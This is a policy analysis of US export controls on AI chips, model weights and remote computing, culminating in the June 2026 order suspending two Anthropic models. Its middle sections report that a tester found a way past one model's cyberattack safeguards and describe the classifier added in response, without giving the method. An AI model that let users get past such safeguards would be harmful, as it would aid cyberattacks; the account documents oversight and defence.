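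Connection speed mattered because a large model does not fit on one chip. Developers split the training among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. Exporters had to use the highest speeds that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, calculated as if every part of the chip were working at once. This left much less room for argument than the terms "specially designed" and "rotational pattern" had in the satellite entry.

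BIS issued the rule without publishing a draft. It said the part on chipmaking equipment would not use Section 1758, because that section requires a comment period and the need was urgent. It controlled the chips unilaterally for "regional stability", the reason it had given for the satellite software. The control that has since mattered most to AI therefore came from outside the process that Congress had designed for new technologies. BIS also extended the rule to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. It did not apply the licence requirement to deemed exports, so American employers could keep sharing controlled chip know-how with Chinese engineers in their laboratories.

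### The A800 and the revision of 2023

About a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip called the A800. It had the same score as the A100, 4,992, but Nvidia had lowered its connection speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so the A800 did not need a licence. Nvidia then lowered the connection speed of the H100, the A100's much faster successor, and sold that version as the H800.

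Nvidia's sale of H800 chips to China was lawful, and BIS had made compliance easy by basing its limits partly on the speed of connections between chips, which Nvidia could reduce without changing the processor. Slower connections slow training somewhat because chips wait for one another, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, after redesigning parts of the process to reduce the effect of the slower connections.

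BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It explained that chips below the first limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", Export Compliance Daily reported. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS made two main changes. It dropped the limit on connection speed, and it added one on performance density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power.

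The revised entry uses total processing performance, or TPP, which counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The A100 does 156 trillion such pairs a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its old score. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with modern transistors.

Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that BIS began separating the most powerful data-centre chips from weaker ones that could still train large AI systems. A chip falls in the upper class if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Any other chip falls in the lower class if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least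 3.2.

If a company cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, on about 275 square millimetres of silicon. Their density would match the A100's, at about 6.0, so all three would still be in the upper class. If the company cut the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the entry, but customers would need four times as many chips, with extra connections and electricity.

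| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | Covered by the 2022 conditions? | Covered by the 2023 conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia slowed the processor but gave the chip fast memory, which the entry did not measure. Fast memory matters most for running a finished model, because the chip must reread the weights from memory for each word or part of a word it produces. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for answering users' questions.

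BIS's 2022 chip control applied to shipments to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also required licences for shipments to other countries of concern and to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated. Without the rule on headquarters, a Chinese company could have had its chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad.

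Forty-three commenters had responded to the first rule. One complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and another that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on it. BIS disagreed that the rule was so complex but simplified the calculation. It also dropped a clause covering "any other item" that performed as well as the listed chips, which exporters had found almost impossible to apply, and added to nine named entries instead. Some commenters wanted more time before such rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The risk of stockpiling is a serious argument against delay when a product is already on sale, but it hardly applies before anyone can buy the product.

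High-end gaming chips can score as well as data-centre chips. BIS did not want to restrict video gaming, so it treated chips differently if their makers had neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. An exporter could send certain gaming chips and chips in the lower class to China by notifying BIS and waiting 25 days to see if it objected.

### Changing the licence policy and leaving the threshold alone

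A threshold determines which sales need a licence, but the government can still change its mind about granting one. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below every published limit. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August agreed to license the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

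In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales to China of the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent US laboratory must test samples, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

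The volume cap does more to protect American customers from shortages than to limit Chinese military use. If Nvidia sells a million of a chip at home, it may sell up to half a million to China. The 2022 rule sought to keep such chips out of China by normally refusing licences. BIS kept a precise technical limit but now uses it to manage the chips' sale rather than to deny them to China.

### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

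A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia and sending its program over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the controls allowed this because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. The chips stayed where the exporter had lawfully sent them, and the customer received only results.

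BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts exports of the chips instead of classifying the rental of their computing power as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

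The limit is 12 million TPP, summed across all the chips that serve these customers. That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of leading developers. At its theoretical top speed of 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, such a cluster would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS had proposed in 2025 to control a model. The rule therefore covers clusters far smaller than those used for the largest training runs, as well as many data centres that mainly run finished models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together if they share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings.

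BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users of an app or online shop see, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat. The same chips could recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight, so the exemption depends on someone checking what the customer is doing. BIS makes data centres and chip exporters do much of this checking, and they must also investigate who owns their customers. A control based on a measurable speed has therefore come to rely on knowledge of the buyer and the use, as the 2021 rule on hacking tools does.

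The second main change concerns diversion, where a buyer in one country passes chips on to another country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file monthly reports. BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or stricter licensing of their own purchases.

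Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. BIS is taking comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about whether past arrangements were legal contestable, so operators may dispute them. There is no evidence yet of the rule's effect because it is so new.

### Evidence on whether the chip controls work

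DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement is some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers.

Chinese chipmakers have limited access to the best equipment and have not made up the shortage of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions at the time.

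The strongest evidence against the controls is the quality of Chinese models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several hard tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, and said V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. American commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed, but DeepSeek had used H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Its success therefore mainly shows how much the connection-speed loophole helped. The loophole alone cannot explain why the best Chinese models have remained within months of the best American ones since then.

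Smuggling is part of the explanation. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, but the figure is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company that US officials suspect of passing on chips, bought $12 billion worth from Nvidia, and that some may have gone to China. Congress is now questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls and other matters, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

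Huang has long argued that the controls mainly hurt American companies. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He had an obvious interest in looser rules, and American policy was not the only cause, because Beijing had already discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Still, his figure fits CSET's 2019 warning that controls would push other countries to make their own chips.

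The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without preventing them from building strong models. Any estimate of how far ahead the United States would be without them is guesswork, because smuggled chips, rented chips and stockpiles built up before each rule obscure the controls' effect. The controls may have delayed China by some months, but there is little evidence that they have kept advanced AI out of the Chinese military, since an army needs far fewer chips to use a model than a company needs to train it.

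### The control on model weights

A company has to ship chips, but it can send model weights as a file. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, BIS explained that it wanted to control weights because someone who obtains those of an advanced model can use all its abilities without training one. They can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A thief can copy the weights without limit, so one leak may be permanent.

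The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An exporter would have needed a licence to send them to any country, and BIS would normally have refused one for most destinations. BIS made an exception for companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met security requirements. The entry also covered weights that a foreign company had produced on advanced chips made with American technology. It did not restrict customers abroad from using a model through an app or a programming interface, because this did not transfer the weights.

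The number 10^26 had appeared in an executive order on AI in October 2023, as the level at which developers had to report to the government. A common rule of thumb for large language models relates it to a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are mostly weights, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A model with a trillion parameters would have to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If H100 chips achieved a third of their theoretical speed, a developer would need about 35,000 of them to perform that many operations in 100 days.

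BIS set the limit just above the models already in use. Companies had stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling models of that size would have been ineffective. The agencies expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. As with quantum computers, BIS set the limit before many products had reached it.

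### A threshold that rises with open models

BIS left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could also adapt a published model and keep the result outside the control if the extra training stayed below a limit of at least 2 × 10^25 operations.

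A note to the entry then tied the control on unpublished models to the best published one. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, and the Energy Department would judge the published model's capability using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", meaning standard tests. BIS would not control an unpublished model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. For example, if matching it took 3 × 10^26 operations, an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled, because a hostile government could download an equivalent for free.

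This was an ingenious answer to foreign availability. The 2020 satellite entry had gone out of date because BIS could change it only by amending the text, whereas this limit would have risen automatically. But open developers, many of the leading ones Chinese, would have determined how fast it rose, and each strong Chinese release would have freed some American models from licensing. Officials would also have had to make estimates that a fixed limit avoids. They would have had to choose tests of capability and then work out how much computation another developer would need to reach the same score, which depends on how good that developer's methods are.

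### Why training computation stood in for capability

BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It based this on research showing that models of a given design improve with more parameters, data and computation. Researchers disagreed about how best to divide a budget between parameters and data, but agreed that more computation generally produced a better model.

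Computing power is also a practical measure because developers set a computing budget before they start, so they know in advance whether a model will need a licence. They cannot know then whether it will be able to help design a pathogen. The number of operations can be calculated, while test scores depend on which test an official picks and how hard the tester tries. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

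The link between computing power and capability holds only while training methods stay the same. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, two years later. A developer could then produce equally dangerous weights while staying far below the threshold.

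DeepSeek's V3, released a few weeks before the rule, shows how much efficient methods could achieve with limited computing power. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. BIS would not have controlled the model in any case, because DeepSeek published the weights.

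Developers also began to get better answers by using more computation after training. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, works through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Two users with the same weights can get different results if one runs the model for a minute and the other for an hour. BIS counted later rounds of training towards the 10^26-operation threshold, but that count excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. Falling prices make this omission more important. Stanford's AI Index reported that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, so a user could make many more attempts at a hard problem for the same money.

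Distillation causes a further problem because it lets a small model learn much of what a large one can do with a fraction of the operations. A developer has the large model answer millions of questions and trains the small model on the answers. BIS did not count the collection and curation of training data, which on one reading leaves out all the computation the large model used to produce the answers.

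Defenders of the measure can reply that rich developers can use better methods too. A company that finds a way to train models with less computation will usually use it to build a stronger model, so the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models at any given time. This defence works if the aim is to protect the leading models, but not if it is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of certain hands, because the computation needed for any fixed ability keeps falling.

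BIS had two goals that called for opposite changes to the threshold. It warned that a terrorist group might steal a model's weights and gain its abilities permanently. Because that danger is fixed, it calls for a threshold that falls over time. BIS also wanted adversaries to stay behind the most advanced models, which calls for a threshold that rises. The note on open models made it rise. By late 2026, with much stronger open models available, the threshold would almost certainly have been well above 10^26, and BIS would have stopped controlling unpublished models whose abilities had seemed alarming in January 2025. BIS argued that controlling such models is pointless once anyone can download an equivalent, but that argument concerns whether controls work and does not make the danger smaller.

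### Objections, withdrawal and repeal

The AI diffusion rule also covered chips, and these controls drew most of the opposition. BIS would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for the 18 partners and for small orders. Most other countries not under arms embargoes would each have had a standard allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that passed a security review could have received larger allowances, up to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027. BIS calculated that these larger allowances would keep foreign clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

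The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the Biden administration had sent the rule for publication in its last days without formally consulting the industry. It called the approach "poorly calibrated" and rejected BIS's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. The complaint about consultation was fair, although BIS had delayed most compliance until 15 May 2025 and invited comments. Whether BIS's claim was right depends on what one counts, because few AI models would have needed a licence, but every large sale of advanced chips outside the partner countries would have needed some form of permission.

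Foreign governments objected to the ranking of countries. The 18 partners included ten members of the European Union but not the other 17, among them Poland, a close military ally, and also left out Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Critics argued that countries with a quota would turn to Chinese suppliers. That argument was weak for 2025, when Huawei could make few chips for export, but a quota lasting several years would have given buyers a reason to prepare to switch.

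BIS had defended the worldwide scope by pointing to Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also argued that releasing advanced AI in stages would give governments time to understand each generation of models before it spread. The first argument has held up, since the administration that withdrew the rule later imposed licence requirements on five of the countries the rule would have covered, for the same reason.

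On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The text still stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty during that time over which parts still applied, since some only restated earlier guidance.

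The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it. BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture chips, and kept its worldwide controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It deleted entry 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights, although the government had by then used a letter to restrict two of Anthropic's hosted models.

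## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026). Lutnick named two products, so his department did not have to describe a kind of AI system or set a threshold for one. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

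### The executive order of 2 June and the release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had issued an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for advanced AI. Under it, developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). The order expressly avoided any mandatory licence or approval, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, argues that the government still had no standard way to check a security claim about a model, and no remedy between doing nothing and shutting it down.

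Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

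Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models. The warning came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took it to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Officials called Anthropic at 1:15 the next afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21.

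### How an "is-informed" letter works

BIS uses an "is-informed" letter to tell a particular company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick wrote to one company about two products it had named itself, so the order left nothing to interpret and needed no new entry on the control list. He did not have to ask for public comment because he was not changing a rule for anyone else. A letter also takes effect at once. His applied to every destination and every foreign person, which under the export rules includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Anthropic's own foreign engineers therefore lost access too.

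According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepted that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for using the rule. But the rule concerns a short list of countries, while the letter required licences worldwide, and the firm knew of no precedent for using the rule that way.

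The other ground was Section 1758. Read literally, it allows interim controls by letter only on technology that the government has already identified through the section's own process, which involves other departments and public comment. The department could answer that an interim power would be of little use if it had to wait for a comment period.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about this on 18 June in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The letter asked whether the department had followed the process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to. He said is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that State, Defense and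 Energy give on licences. That may be right for the rule on military intelligence, but it does not explain how the department met the conditions of Section 1758.

### Two accounts of the dispute

The administration says it acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to deal with a serious danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon, and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. Another official complained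 to Fox Business of Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

According to Anthropic, the government recalled a widely used product over a minor weakness without explaining its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few simple, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. Before the release, the company, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every such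 attempt, and that developers could hardly release new models if one narrow weakness justified a recall.

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act and that it had not withdrawn the models when the letter came. They disagree about how much warning it had and how serious the weakness was. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. That supports its view of the incident, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they don't show what a more determined attacker could have obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so officials had reason to care about the safeguards on Fable 5, its public counterpart.

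The government does not appear to have published its technical evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not a telephone call. He also said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair summary, their finding about the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

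Some critics suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, while Sacks denied any connection. The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. The department lifted the order once the two sides had agreed on new safeguards and closer cooperation, which fits its claim that it wanted a remedy.

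### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost daily. The company trained another classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests, which then go to an older model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious weaknesses and misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

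Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate weaknesses in safeguards. The draft considers how far a weakness takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to exploit and how easily others could find it. If an agreed scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same quantities.

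On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had also committed to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because officials could choose who used it. Fable 5 was for the public and remained unavailable.

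Four days later Lutnick withdrew the whole order, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Another developer in the same position would therefore not know how much it had to do to get an order lifted.

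### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the engineer receives an answer but not the model weights. The licence requirement applies only if the department shows that something it controls has left the country or reached a foreign person.

The weights are the easiest case. Giving a foreign national a copy of unpublished weights looks much like giving them a secret design, and a licence rule could plausibly cover Anthropic employees who handle the weights. Such a rule would not affect ordinary customers, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

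Customers can use the model but do not receive a copy of it. Under BIS's long-standing advice on remote computing, using software this way is not an export unless the provider transfers the source code or know-how. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, according to a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, because the technology is not revealed. A foreign national in the United States may also use a compiled program, the form a computer runs, without a licence for its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

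The government could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, the argument fails for the same reason that BIS does not treat compiled programs as source code. But that comparison applies only to access by people inside the United States, since sending a compiled program abroad is an export. The comparison is also weaker if distillation is easier than reconstructing source code, which depends on how many questions a provider lets one customer ask.

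Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead treat the models' answers as the export. American rules control information needed to develop certain items, and since a 2021 rule on hacking tools this has included some know-how for developing intrusion software. An answer that taught a foreign user to write such software might therefore need a licence. This is probably the government's best argument for regulating some uses of a hosted model. But it would cover only particular answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying the controlled items their answers would help to develop. To justify a total ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

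In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about whether an agency already has it. BIS was also more cautious five months after the June letter, when it addressed rented AI chips by licensing exports of the chips themselves.

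Anthropic might also have argued that it had already made the models public, since BIS does not control published software. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible. But it is hard to reconcile with the company's strongest point, that customers never receive the model, because that suggests Anthropic sold access to a service and did not publish the software.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed the only known lawsuit over the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act and every other law it might rely on, and that Congress had protected the models' answers from such controls as informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize executive decisions of great economic or political importance.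 The company dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers record in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court has decided whether access to a hosted model is an export.

### Customers and foreign politicians

Many customers build a model into a sales system or a programming tool, which may switch to the newest version automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to trace every system that sent requests to Fable 5 and find out which foreign employees could access it. Even if Anthropic had been able to check the nationality of its own users, it could not easily have known who was using its customers' products. Legion told the court that losing the model threatened its survival.

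More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Many of them had a practical interest because they find and repair software flaws for a living. The order, like the 2013 control on intrusion software, restricted a tool that defenders also used.

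Politicians in other countries used the order to argue for building AI at home. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls it can disconnect others. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers. Several of these politicians were campaigning or out of office, and their statements do not show that any government changed its purchases because of the order.

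Allies had also used Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. On 5 June, the administration told its own security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system they depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later the administration made Anthropic switch off a system that allied governments depended on. Martin Chorzempa, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), repeated the common warning that export controls encourage buyers to find other suppliers. An 18-day interruption may have been too short to make many of them switch, but customers now know that it can happen again.

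### Compared with a normal Section 1758 control

BIS's control on peptide synthesisers, which it wrote under the section's full procedure, shows how much the department saved by sending a letter.

| | Peptide synthesisers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From first notice to control | 27 months | About four hours |
| Public comments | Five on the inquiry, none on the draft | Not invited |
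| What defined the scope | Automation and the amount of peptide a machine can make | Two product names |
| Whom it bound | Every American exporter | Anthropic |
| Other countries | Australia Group members agreed to the same control | None |
| End | No fixed date | Withdrawn after 18 days |

Speed matters more for a weakness in a model's safeguards than for a laboratory machine. If the danger had been as serious as officials believed, a comment period would have given attackers months to exploit the weakness. A hosted model is also unusually easy to control quickly because all use goes through the provider, who can stop it within hours and restore it later, whereas BIS cannot recall a chip from a foreign warehouse. Once a model's weights are public, the developer has lost control of them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,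 and a letter to the developer has much less effect.

The letter also avoided the problems with definitions that had affected the controls on satellite and intrusion software. Lutnick could correct the June order with two more notices, so the letter fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse well, although the interruption did harm that the government could not undo.

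The department acted without a public process, in which outsiders could have told officials which foreign models found the same flaws and that an order against foreigners would also cut off Americans. Officials may have known that Americans would lose access, since they had already asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether. If so, they used a law about foreign access to get a domestic result that the law does not directly provide for.

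Other developers also learned very little from the letter about where the limit lay. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That amounts to a capability threshold, but the government had not published a way to measure it. Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS knew which technical features worried it, the agency could write a temporary entry, as it had for the satellite software, to give the industry a common understanding.

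Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency for such cases. It would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary remedy in proportion to the danger, and publish a written decision within 30 days or let the order lapse. Rasser answers the objection that companies might capture the agency by saying that a private report from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary had already set off a worldwide shutdown in June. Capacity may be the harder problem. By Rasser's figures, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. To reach its own judgement in three days, an agency would need to have studied the model beforehand, which again raises the question of whether testing before release should stay voluntary.

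### Whether other developers received letters

The House members asked Lutnick whether other AI developers had received or would receive similar letters. No other letter appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because is-informed letters are confidential and the June one became known only when Anthropic announced it. A company that received a narrower order might be able to comply without its customers noticing.

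The government has influenced at least one other release without a known order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, calling this a short-term step. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as government-approved. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Developers can still legally decline to join the voluntary framework, but since June they have had to consider that they might receive a letter.

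## Ways to define an AI capability in a control

Lutnick named two products, so he did not have to define an AI capability. Other developers can only tell whether a rule covers them if someone describes the capability in terms they can check against their own models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for advanced AI, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

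Governments and companies have described AI by its use and training data, by the dangerous tasks it can do, and by its score on a test. China's latest proposal combines all three.

### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries to their catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, often by operating other software. The remaining entries cover biomedicine and solar power.

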